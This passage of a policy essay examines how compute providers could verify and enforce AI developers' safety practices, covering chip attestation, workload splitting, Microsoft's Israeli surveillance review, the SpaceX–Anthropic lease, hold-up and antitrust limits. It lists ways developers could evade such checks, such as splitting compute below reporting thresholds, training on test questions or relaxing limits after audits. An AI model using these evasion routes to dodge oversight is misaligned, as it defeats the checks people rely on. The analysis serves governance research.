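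3. The chip runs the test and signs a statement with a key that the manufacturer built in. The statement contains the result and the fingerprints of the program and the model.
4. The provider checks the signature and the fingerprints without ever seeing the model.

The provider would then know that a particular model had taken the agreed test, but it would also have to make sure that the developer released the same model. It could require a new test whenever the fingerprint changed, but even a small update changes the fingerprint, and developers update their models often. The signature also does not show that the test was good, or that the developer had not trained the model on the test questions.

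In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought that confidential computing could let customers prove such details, but only after further research and development. Proving that something did not happen is harder. If a developer rents a million chip-hours and proves what it did with 950,000 of them, the 50,000 left unaccounted for are too few to train one of the largest models but enough to fine-tune one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed chip design, FlexHEG, that could support such proofs by accounting for all of a chip's work. The design was still at an early stage in April 2026.

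Confidential computing is also designed to keep providers from inspecting customers' work, so a provider that sold it without requiring any proofs would know even less about that work than before.

### Resale and split workloads

When one company resells another's capacity, no single firm has all the information. If CoreWeave rents machines to Microsoft, which rents them to a developer, CoreWeave bills only Microsoft. It can measure the machines but may not know who is using them. Microsoft knows who the developer is but may have to ask CoreWeave for power data. If the developer then sells access to a model, only the developer may know who its users are. A provider at the start of the chain could write a pass-down clause that requires every reseller to keep records and hand them over after an incident, but resellers might regard their customer lists as trade secrets.

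When a developer rents from several providers, each sees only part of its use. If a developer buys enough capacity for 5 × 10^25 calculations from each of three providers, each could truthfully report that the developer's use of its chips stayed below 10^26, although the total was 1.5 × 10^26. Heim and colleagues compare this with criminals who split a bank transfer to keep each part below the reporting limit, and recommend that providers standardise and combine their reports. Rahman and Tajdari cite Seferis and Fist (2025), who argue that authorities can detect this kind of splitting if every provider can reliably classify the work on its own chips.

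A developer may also split its work among providers for ordinary commercial reasons. Anthropic, for example, may train a model with one provider and test it with another, so if Google found no sign of a safety test on its chips, it could not conclude that Anthropic had skipped the test. A provider that supplied a third of a developer's compute could not tell whether the developer devoted 10% of the total to safety research.

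### Which safety conditions a provider could check

| Condition | How the provider could check it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Use no more than an agreed amount of compute | Billing and hardware data | The developer rents more elsewhere |
| Use this capacity only for inference | Billing and hardware data | The developer disguises training |
| Wait a month between training and release | Billing and hardware data, plus the public release date | The developer continues training elsewhere |
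| Run an agreed safety test before release | Developer's cooperation or an outside auditor | The developer trains the model on the test |
| Keep certain data out of training | Developer's cooperation or an outside auditor | The developer shows only part of the data |
| Vet customers and block banned uses | Developer's cooperation or an outside auditor | The auditor sees an unrepresentative sample |
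| Limit which staff can reach the model weights | Developer's cooperation or an outside auditor | The developer relaxes the limits after the audit |
| Train no dangerous model on undisclosed hardware | No reliable way | The provider does not know where to look |
| Make a serious effort to find unknown dangers | No reliable way | Nobody knows what a full effort would have found |
| Release no model with a hidden flaw | No reliable way | The developer may not know of the flaw either |

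A provider could check the first three conditions without seeing much confidential information, but a developer could satisfy all of them and still release a dangerous model without testing it. Checking most safety-relevant usage requires the developer's cooperation or an audit, and the provider would have to negotiate for that access. A developer would often be more willing to give it to an outside auditor, particularly if the provider is also a competitor. The auditor could examine the test records, customer files and access logs, and tell the provider only whether the developer had met the standard.

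The last three conditions would be poor grounds for a discount, because the provider would be paying for assurances that careless developers can give as easily as careful ones. The provider could instead base the discount on something related that it can check. For hidden flaws, it might require developers to let outside researchers examine the model for a fixed number of weeks.

### Microsoft and the Israeli army's surveillance data

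The best-documented case of a cloud provider investigating how a customer used its services concerns an army rather than an AI developer. On 6 August 2025, +972 Magazine, the Guardian and Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit comparable to the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, +972's article, drew on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, although the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

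Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan deadly airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company had not known about the surveillance and had worked with the unit on cybersecurity. The army said it followed international law and later denied that Microsoft stored or processed data for it.

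In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had reviewed its work for the Israeli military by interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents, with help from an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had violated Microsoft's terms. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

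After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Microsoft's standard terms prohibited the use of its services for mass surveillance of civilians, so the main issue was whether the unit had done this. But Microsoft had also promised customers privacy. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had never accessed the ministry's content. The investigators had instead relied on Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

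These records were enough to support parts of the press reports. They contained evidence of the ministry's storage use in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including ones for cloud storage and AI services, but continued to supply it with other products, including cybersecurity.

Storage records can show how much data a customer keeps and where, but they look much the same whether the customer is storing thousands of terabytes of phone calls or of satellite images. The reporters learned what the data was from people who knew about the project. Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft was therefore limited by its promise to its customers, whether or not it could technically have opened the files.

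Microsoft acted seven weeks after the first report, and by then the recordings had apparently been moved. The unit transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of that report, according to sources quoted in *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian article republished by the Irish Examiner. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli army responded to the Guardian's request for comment. A public accusation can thus give a customer time to remove the evidence before the provider finishes its review.

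Some people at Microsoft may have known more than its billing records showed. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at the Israeli subsidiary had received fairly clear hints about the audio files. In internal documents from 2023, Microsoft estimated that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, which gave the sales staff little reason to ask awkward questions. Globes reported in *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* that the head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an internal investigation into claims that the local office had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers from the office's governance department left too. Microsoft declined to comment on the report.

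In October 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) and other human-rights groups called on Microsoft to go further and suspend all business that contributed to serious abuses by the Israeli authorities. In May 2026, the digital-rights group EFF and four other organisations asked the company to publish its findings. According to Globes, Israeli defence units had meanwhile moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google.

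Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* closed the case in June 2026 without changing the factual findings. As The Decoder noted, nobody had examined the contents of the military data, and the report did not mention the departures in Israel. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national-security contracts and a review of how it oversees employees with security clearances from foreign governments. It also promised regular policy reviews, more guidance for staff and better ways for employees to raise concerns, including anonymously. None of these measures gives Microsoft new access to its customers' data, so it will still depend largely on employees and outsiders to learn what customers store.

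## The threat to withdraw capacity

A provider that suspects a developer of rushing a safety test could rarely prove it in court. It has an easier remedy if it can end the contract without giving a reason, as AWS can with customers on its standard terms. A developer that would struggle to replace the chips then has to keep the provider satisfied, even about conduct the contract doesn't mention. In May 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, publicly made a threat of this kind to Anthropic. But SpaceX had reasons not to carry it out, and it could also use the power to withdraw capacity to demand more money.

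### How a valuable contract enforces conduct

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why firms keep promises that no court could enforce. They considered sellers whose customers discover a product's quality only after buying it. Such a seller can make a quick profit by charging the full price for poor goods, but it then loses its repeat customers. It stays honest if the price is far enough above its costs that the future profits from those customers are worth more than the quick profit.

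Klein and Murphy (1988) applied this idea to suppliers and dealers in *Vertical Restraints as Contract Enforcement Mechanisms*. Suppose a brewer wants its distributors to throw away stale beer. The brewer can give each distributor an exclusive territory, which makes the business profitable, and drop any distributor it catches selling stale beer. A distributor that sells stale beer then risks losing the profits from its territory, even though the territory does not make fresh beer any more profitable than stale beer.

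A compute provider could use a valuable contract in the same way. Each month, the developer gains R from the contract compared with its outside option, before paying for any precautions. Complying with the provider's wishes costs C a month, and the provider detects a breach with probability p in any month. The discount factor δ is what a dollar received next month is worth today.

A developer that always complies gets R − C each month, which is worth (R − C)/(1 − δ) in total. If it skips the precautions for one month, it saves C but has a chance p of losing the contract from the next month on. Compliance therefore pays if

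C ≤ δp(R − C)/(1 − δ).

The right-hand side is the developer's expected loss from one month's breach. The table shows it for δ = 0.99 and C = $2 million.

| Monthly gain from the contract (R) | Chance of detection per month (p) | Expected loss from a breach | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.1 | $29.7 million | Yes |
| $5 million | 0.01 | $3.0 million | Yes |
| $2.5 million | 0.1 | $5.0 million | Yes |
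| $2.5 million | 0.01 | $0.5 million | No |

The threat can be much cheaper for the provider than a discount. If the provider detected 10% of breaches and never wrongly accused a careful developer, a discount that the developer could lose for only one month at a time would have to be $20 million a month. With the threat of termination, the developer only has to be just over $2.2 million a month better off than it would be elsewhere, because it risks losing all its future gains at once. The provider may not have to pay for this gain if the developer already prefers its chips to the alternatives. But it can't charge so much that the developer would do equally well elsewhere, because termination would then cost the developer nothing.

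The threat also weakens if the contract may end for reasons unrelated to the developer's conduct, because a developer that may lose its chips anyway has less to lose from a breach. In the first row of the table, a 5% monthly chance of this would reduce the expected loss from a breach to $4.7 million. Above about 12%, compliance would no longer pay.

A known end date has a similar effect. With the same figures, a developer that planned to leave on a fixed date would comply until the last six months and then stop.

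### SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic

In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, along with its data centres in Memphis. Colossus 1, the older of these, had more capacity than Grok's users needed. Anthropic had too little capacity and had to limit how much its customers could use its models. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage had grown at a rate of 80-fold a year in early 2026, when the company had planned for tenfold growth.

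On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk, who had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, now approved of the company, but wrote on X that SpaceX could take the chips back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found no such condition in the press release and could not establish whether the contract had one.

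Both companies have since described the agreements to investors. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares their filings, and the passages it quotes mention only a right to terminate on notice. Anthropic's draft prospectus gave an intermediate figure for the total, according to a Reuters report cited in IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026).

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June | Anthropic's draft, reported in September | Anthropic's filing, October |
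|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | – | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion | Up to $84.5 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| When either side can first give notice | After three months | – | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |

Cape Fear Advisors calculated the June total from the monthly rate. By June the deal covered about 325,000 chips, so the full rate came to roughly $5.27 per chip-hour. The October total is a ceiling, which the companies can reduce or cancel under certain conditions, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

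On 28 May, Musk described SpaceX's deal with Anthropic as a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel on 90 days' notice. According to Reuters, he said SpaceX had asked for the short term and would give Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", but might need the chips back if compute became very scarce. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* noted that most coverage had presented it as a three-year deal. Under the June prospectus, the shortest possible commitment was three months plus 90 days' notice, or about 180 days.

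Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, asked whether SpaceX should publish the agreements. In a letter to the SEC on 1 June, SpaceX argued that its business did not depend substantially on them, partly because either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences". It added that it could easily rent the chips to others or use them itself.

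Once the initial periods end, SpaceX can therefore give notice over a safety concern, or for any other reason, without needing a clause about harming humanity. Anthropic could not ask a court to decide whether the concern was justified. The clause that Musk described would matter mainly if it allowed SpaceX to act sooner.

### What would count as harming humanity

Klein and Leffler's theory does not require a standard that a court could apply, but the developer has to know what it must do to keep the contract. The brewer's distributors know to throw away stale beer. Anthropic cannot tell from Musk's post whether SpaceX would object to a model that helped a criminal commit fraud, to one with dangerous abilities that nobody had misused, or only to one that had caused a catastrophe.

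In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). On a broad reading, creating such risks would be enough for SpaceX to object to Anthropic's ordinary business, whatever precautions Anthropic took.

On a narrow reading, SpaceX would act only after serious harm. Suppose a careless developer caused such harm once in 1,000 months on average, and a careful one never did. Then p would be 0.001. Even with a monthly gain of $5 million, the expected loss from a month's breach would be only about $300,000, so the developer would not spend $2 million to avoid it. A threat based on specific practices, such as running an agreed test, would work better because the provider could notice a breach before it caused harm.

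Musk's judgement is also hard to predict. He changed his mind about Anthropic within three months, after meeting its senior leaders. The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg that the deal had an 80% chance of surviving for two years, and that the main uncertainty was Musk. That implies a chance of about 0.9% each month that the deal ends. If none of that risk depended on Anthropic's conduct, it would cut the expected loss in the first row of the table from $29.7 million to about $15.4 million, and the threat would still work in that example.

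### A competitor that needs the rent

SpaceX competes with Anthropic. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the company's control of both AI models and data centres as a competitive advantage, and says that the company expects to keep enlarging Grok. Withdrawing the chips would weaken a rival and free capacity for SpaceX's own models. Anthropic, customers and regulators would therefore have reason to suspect that a complaint about safety was a pretext. SpaceX might also judge Anthropic more harshly than it judges its own developers at xAI, because xAI has no contract under which it could lose its chips.

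But SpaceX earns a great deal from renting to its rivals. An unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (about $5.03 billion), up from 19.5% in the second quarter. Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic. The amount is also close to the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute that quarter, although Cape Fear Advisors notes that neither company's filing links the two figures. By late November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

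At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as all of SpaceX's other customers paid in the third quarter. Most of this rent is probably profit, not counting the cost of the buildings and chips, which SpaceX has already paid for. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, told Roytburg that electricity was the only significant running cost of Colossus 1. Chkaiban's estimates of the deal's revenue were far too low, but his reasoning about costs does not depend on them.

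SpaceX's loss from carrying out its threat would depend on how quickly it could find other customers and how much they paid. Suppose the chips stood idle for two months and then earned 20% less than before. SpaceX would lose $6.2 billion over those two months and $620 million in every month after that. If the new customers instead paid 20% more, SpaceX would make up for the idle period ten months after they started paying, and gain from then on.

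The threat is stronger when chips are scarce, because the developer has more trouble finding capacity elsewhere and the provider can more easily find another customer. In a glut, the developer could move and the provider would hesitate to lose the rent. But the danger from AI does not depend on whether chips are scarce, so the provider could learn of a serious problem when its leverage is weakest.

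SpaceX's position may also change early in 2027. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, Google can give 90 days' notice on its SpaceX contract after 31 December 2026. Anthropic can start giving notice on its contract in January 2027. If SpaceX threatened one of them, the other might look for a more dependable supplier.

A provider also has to want safer conduct enough to give up money for it. Under the published terms, SpaceX earns no more if Anthropic is careful, so the threat depends largely on Musk's personal convictions. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Roytburg that Musk was once among the most vocal in warning that AI threatened humanity's existence, but now predicts a world of abundance. Musk controls shareholder votes at SpaceX, so investors could hardly stop him from giving up the rent for safety, or from ending the contract over a personal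 dispute.

### Three months' warning

As of early December 2026, neither company can give notice. If SpaceX gives notice as soon as the agreements allow, it could withdraw capacity under one of them in April 2027 and under the other at the end of May. Under the June terms, it could have withdrawn by early November 2026. The later agreements give Anthropic more security and postpone SpaceX's threat by about five months.

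The delay has little effect on deterrence if the developer expects a long relationship. In the first row of the table, suppose the developer keeps its chips for three months after the provider detects a breach and takes no precautions during that time. The expected loss from a breach falls only from $29.7 million to about $28.2 million, because the developer still loses everything it would have earned later.

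The threat to withdraw capacity is less effective against a danger that already exists. If a developer were running a model that helped people attack computer networks, it could keep running the model throughout the notice period. It could also copy the model's weights to another provider. Anthropic, for example, already rents from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. SpaceX could interrupt the model immediately only if it had a separate right of suspension, and then only on its own machines.

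Anthropic may not expect a long relationship either. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would give up SpaceX's capacity first, because SpaceX's monthly bill is higher than the average for each other supplier Anthropic names, and Anthropic says it will replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. Anthropic would lose less from SpaceX ending the agreements early as that replacement got closer.

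Anthropic's multi-year contracts with the large cloud companies are cheaper, so losing one would probably cost it more than losing SpaceX's. The wider problem with the threat is that those companies have no comparable right to leave at short notice, while SpaceX, which will soon have that right, sells capacity that Anthropic appears to regard as an expensive stopgap. SpaceX still has considerable leverage for now because other chips are scarce. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay it $3.1 billion a month, close to the $3.3 billion a month that Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter.

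### Using the same threat to raise the price

A provider can use its power to withdraw capacity for profit instead of safety. Once a developer has built its business around certain chips, the provider can threaten to take them away unless the developer pays more. Economists call it hold-up when one firm exploits commitments its partner has made that would be costly to reverse.

On a podcast in November 2026, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya described how SpaceX could do this. He argued that if data-centre capacity became scarce, SpaceX could cancel the agreements and offer Anthropic new ones at two to three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept (IT之家, *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议*, 2026). Palihapitiya expected scarcity because newly elected Democratic governors might end tax breaks for data centres and slow their construction. In Texas, the governor-elect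 had campaigned for a pause in approving new data centres.

Musk did not deny that SpaceX could do this. He replied that the contract carried a risk for SpaceX too, since its revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap. He had earlier said that the deal might be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price, or might end (Stocktwits, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*).

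A doubling of the price seems possible only in an extreme shortage. It would raise the full monthly bill to $6.2 billion, more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue of about $5.7 billion in the third quarter. Even with its revenue growing, Anthropic would weigh that price against using less compute, charging its customers more or speeding up deliveries from other suppliers. IT之家 noted that Anthropic could itself renegotiate or leave if its capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft arrived sooner than expected.

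Replacing the chips within 90 days would be difficult, however. Musk said SpaceX needs eight or nine months to bring a data centre into operation, and competitors usually need two and a half years. Anthropic has also warned investors that some of its other suppliers depend on outside financing and, without it, might deliver capacity late, at a different price or not at all. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are conditional or can be terminated, and it expects to pay only about 2% of that sum by the end of September 2027. SpaceX could give notice well before most of this capacity arrives.

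Hold-up would also weaken the provider's ability to enforce safety. Every extra dollar the developer pays reduces R, the gain it would lose through termination. Suppose the monthly gain is $5 million and the provider detects 1% of breaches. If the provider raises the price by $1 million a month, the expected loss from a breach falls from about $3.0 million to just under $2 million, so the developer stops taking a precaution that costs $2 million. To keep its influence over safety, the provider would have to charge less than its bargaining power would allow.

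The mere possibility of hold-up can change what a developer invests in. For example, OpenAI can pay CoreWeave for stricter security at the data centres it uses, but a developer that might have to leave within three months, or pay much more to stay, would get less value from such improvements.

A long contract at a fixed price prevents hold-up. But if the provider cannot leave early, it also cannot threaten to withdraw capacity, and that threat might have encouraged the developer to act more safely. The two firms could preserve the threat by allowing early termination only for safety reasons, although someone would then have to decide whether those reasons were genuine.

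### When losing chips makes a developer less safe

Withdrawing capacity may delay a dangerous model if the developer hasn't trained it yet, but could increase the risk if the model already exists. In the race model by Jensen and colleagues, safety falls when a developer has less compute for safety work but its system stays as capable. Suppose a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster and α, the response of safety to extra compute, is 0.5. If the developer loses half the chips it uses for safety work and keeps its model in service, the chance of disaster rises from 20% to about 26%.

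A developer could protect its safety work and cut something else. In early 2026, Anthropic responded to its compute shortage partly by limiting how much customers could use its models, and it relaxed some of these limits when it got access to Colossus 1. This suggests that customers bear at least part of a shortage. It does not show what happened to safety work, or what a developer would do if it suddenly lost a much larger share of its chips.

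Financial pressure would probably make matters worse. A developer that served fewer customers would lose revenue while still owing minimum payments to its other suppliers. It might shorten tests to release a profitable model sooner, or keep a customer it would otherwise have dropped. If the accident that led to the termination also brought lawsuits, the developer would have even less money for repairs and investigations.

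Moving in a hurry creates further risks. The developer might copy model weights to data centres with weaker protection, or leave a copy behind on the old machines. Staff who normally test models or watch for misuse might have to help with the move. Ninety days would give the developer time to plan some of the move, and Musk's promised off-ramp might give it longer, but a promise on social media is a weak basis for planning.

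Termination could still be justified if the developer refused to stop something very dangerous. The provider would then have to weigh the harm of leaving the capacity in place against the harm of a disorderly exit. It usually cannot tell which chips run safety tests and which serve customers, so it could not reliably spare the safety work by switching off only some machines.

### A narrower right to withdraw

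The main argument for a right to withdraw capacity is that nobody can list every dangerous practice in advance. A contract signed in 2026 may last until 2029 or longer, while AI developers keep finding new ways to train and use their models. A provider with this right could act on new evidence without waiting for a new law or a court judgment. Losing access to several billion dollars' worth of chips would also matter to a developer that could easily afford a fine.

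SpaceX's version of the right is a poor way to get these benefits, because SpaceX competes with Anthropic, need not give a reason for withdrawing capacity, and can use the same notice to raise the price. Anthropic might reasonably respond by finding other suppliers instead of taking more precautions.

The provider and developer could agree on a narrower right to withdraw capacity. The contract would name practices that an outside assessor can check, such as running certain tests before a release, and would let the assessor add new ones when evidence of a new danger emerged. Only the assessor could decide whether the developer had breached the contract. After withdrawing capacity on safety grounds, the provider could not use the chips for its own models for a year, or rent them back to the developer at a higher price. These rules would remove much of the profit from a false accusation, but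 they would also make a justified withdrawal more expensive, so a provider that did not care strongly about safety might never use the right.

The provider could reduce that expense by withdrawing only some of the capacity. If it permanently took back 5% after each breach, the developer's monthly gain might also fall by 5%. With a gain of $5 million and a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss from one breach would be about $2.5 million, still enough to make a $2 million precaution worthwhile. With a 1% chance of detection, the expected loss would be about $250,000, so the provider would need better checks or a much larger cut. At the full SpaceX rate, a 5% cut would put about $155 million of monthly rent at risk instead of $3.1 billion. SpaceX could more easily find another customer for that capacity, and Anthropic could absorb the loss without moving its models in a hurry.

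## Rival providers, competition law and common rules

A provider that attaches safety conditions to its capacity risks losing customers to one that does not. Existing customers may stay if moving is expensive, but this protects the provider least when a developer is choosing a new supplier. The provider could try to agree on common conditions with its competitors, though doing so may break competition law, or it could support a law that binds them all. So far, governments have mostly required providers to identify their customers rather than check how safely they behave.

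### One provider with a condition, one without

Suppose providers A and B offer identical capacity, which costs each of them $100 million a year to supply. A developer already rents from A, and moving to B would cost it $8 million in engineers' time and lost business. B is willing to charge as little as $100 million, so A can charge up to $108 million before the developer leaves.

Provider A now requires the developer to run safety tests and vet its customers, at a cost of C. Staying costs the developer C on top of A's price, while leaving still costs $108 million, so A can charge at most $108 million − C.

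| Cost of the condition (C) | Highest price A can charge | A's profit | Does the condition survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $108 million | $8 million | – |
| $5 million | $103 million | $3 million | Yes |
| $8 million | $100 million | None | Only just |
| $10 million | $98 million | −$2 million | No |

The condition lasts only if it costs the developer less than switching providers. Even then, A has to charge a lower price to keep it. In the second row, A gives up $5 million of profit, which makes sense only if safer conduct is worth at least that much to A or its owners are willing to lose the money. If A gains from safer conduct, it could accept a small loss on the rent and keep a more expensive condition.

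The developer would pay to move only once, but it bears the cost of the condition every year. If it expects to need the capacity for three years, a condition that costs $5 million a year adds up to $15 million, and A cannot profitably keep the customer. A could do so only if the condition cost less than about $2.7 million a year.

A developer choosing its first provider has no existing work to move, so B can win its business even when A's condition costs little to meet. A's condition would then apply to a shrinking group of old customers. The developers most likely to stay would be those that already took the precautions and found the condition easy to meet. A's customers would look safer on average, as borrowers with sustainability-linked loans did, but the careless developers would be just as careless at B, which doesn't check their precautions.

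### Where developers can go

Anthropic rents from several providers at once, so it has already done much of the work of learning to use each one. If one of them introduced an unwelcome condition, Anthropic could place its next order elsewhere, though its take-or-pay commitments would make it harder to abandon existing orders. Long contracts like these protect conditions already in them and make new ones difficult to add. The provider's best chance to introduce a condition is at signing, which is also when the developer can most easily choose a competitor.

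A few developers, including Google and SpaceX, can train models in their own data centres, where no outside provider can set conditions on the work. Other developers could build their own, but this takes years and costs billions of dollars, so the option is more useful in negotiating a future contract than in a dispute about the present one.

A developer that disliked an American provider's safety condition could also rent compute abroad, in the same places that Chinese companies have used to get around American restrictions on chip exports, although it might worry about the security of its model weights there. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new American rule on data centres that serve such Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and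 Thailand, because of concern that the chips might end up with forbidden customers.

A shortage of chips makes all these alternatives worse, so a provider can more easily insist on safety, but the shortage doesn't give it a reason to. In the example, suppose B has no free capacity for four months and the developer would lose $3 million a month while it waited. The cost of switching rises from $8 million to $20 million, so the developer would accept the $10 million condition rather than switch. But A could use the same shortage to charge $120 million without any condition, so imposing the condition still costs A $10 million.

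Some laws are designed to make switching providers cheaper. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to remove obstacles to leaving. They can't require more than two months' notice to start a switch, and from 12 January 2027 they can't charge customers for switching or for transferring their data. If such charges made up $3 million of the $8 million switching cost, removing them would leave $5 million, and A could no longer sustain a condition that cost $6 million. The law is meant to strengthen competition, but competition also makes safety conditions easier to escape.

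The effect is probably small for the largest developers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Moving it would cost $100 at an illustrative fee of 5 cents per gigabyte. Training data take up more space, but the main obstacles are adapting software to different chips and finding enough free capacity, and the Data Act does not add capacity. Fixed-term contracts can also still include penalties for leaving early, so Anthropic could not simply use the Act to get out of its minimum payments.

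### What providers may agree with one another

If providers A and B both adopted the condition, the developer could not avoid it by switching from one to the other. But competition law treats an agreement between competitors much more strictly than a decision each makes alone.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, without asking whether they had any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which first requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The defendants can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have achieved it in a less restrictive way.

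Safety alone may not count as such a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because it rested on the idea that competition itself was harmful. Compute providers that agreed to stop undercutting each other on safety would have to avoid the same argument.

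Competitors can still help write safety standards, as long as they do not abuse the process. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential American fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against allowing plastic pipes, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel pipe makers said that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, but the Supreme Court refused to exempt them from antitrust law. A compute standard written by the largest cloud companies could face a similar challenge if it excluded their smaller rivals.

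Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, but exempts those that meet four conditions. They must improve production or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only necessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. In a well-known example from 1999, the European Commission allowed washing machine manufacturers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models. Buyers would pay more for a machine but save on electricity, and the Commission estimated the benefit to society at more than seven times the added purchase cost.

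The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on sustainability agreements. A common sustainability standard is unlikely to break the law if companies can freely join and exceed it, the process is open, and they share no more sensitive information than necessary. The standard must also either avoid a significant rise in prices or cover companies with no more than 20% of the market. The three largest cloud companies exceed that share, so they would depend on the price test. The guidelines define sustainability broadly, including human rights and resilient infrastructure, but do not mention AI safety.

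The requirement to benefit consumers is especially hard to meet for precautions that protect third parties. Under the guidelines, a benefit to society counts only to the extent that it reaches consumers in the affected market. The earlier safety programme cost $350 and prevented $1,200 of harm to third parties. If customers bore the whole cost but were only a quarter of the people protected, their share of the benefit would be $300, which is less than the $350 they paid. The agreement would fail this test even though society gained $850.

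| What the providers do | Main legal risk |
|---|---|
| Agree on the size of a safety discount or surcharge | Courts may treat it as price-fixing |
| Agree to refuse any developer that fails a test | Courts may treat it as a boycott |
| Pool records of what each developer rents | The records may reveal prices, plans and spare capacity |
| Help an independent body write a standard, then decide separately whether to use it | Lower, if the standard does not favour its authors |
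| Jointly ask for a law | Low in the US, where antitrust law generally protects lobbying |

Providers have few ways to get advance assurance that cooperating with rivals would not break competition law. The US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In 2014 they said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, and a similar statement about AI could help. Egan and Heim (2023) asked the US government for guidance on what information providers could share in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, their proposal for checking compute customers, discussed below.

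### The lawsuit over a joint slowdown

This legal risk became real on 18 September 2026, when four American subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI progress, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Six days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for developers to cooperate on such a slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

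The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down for safety on its own, but they object to the companies doing so together. If courts took the same view of compute contracts, providers could lawfully adopt safety conditions individually, but developers can escape conditions that only some providers impose.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. No court has accepted the plaintiffs' argument, but the case suggests that a provider should be careful about announcing that it will adopt a safety condition if its competitors do.

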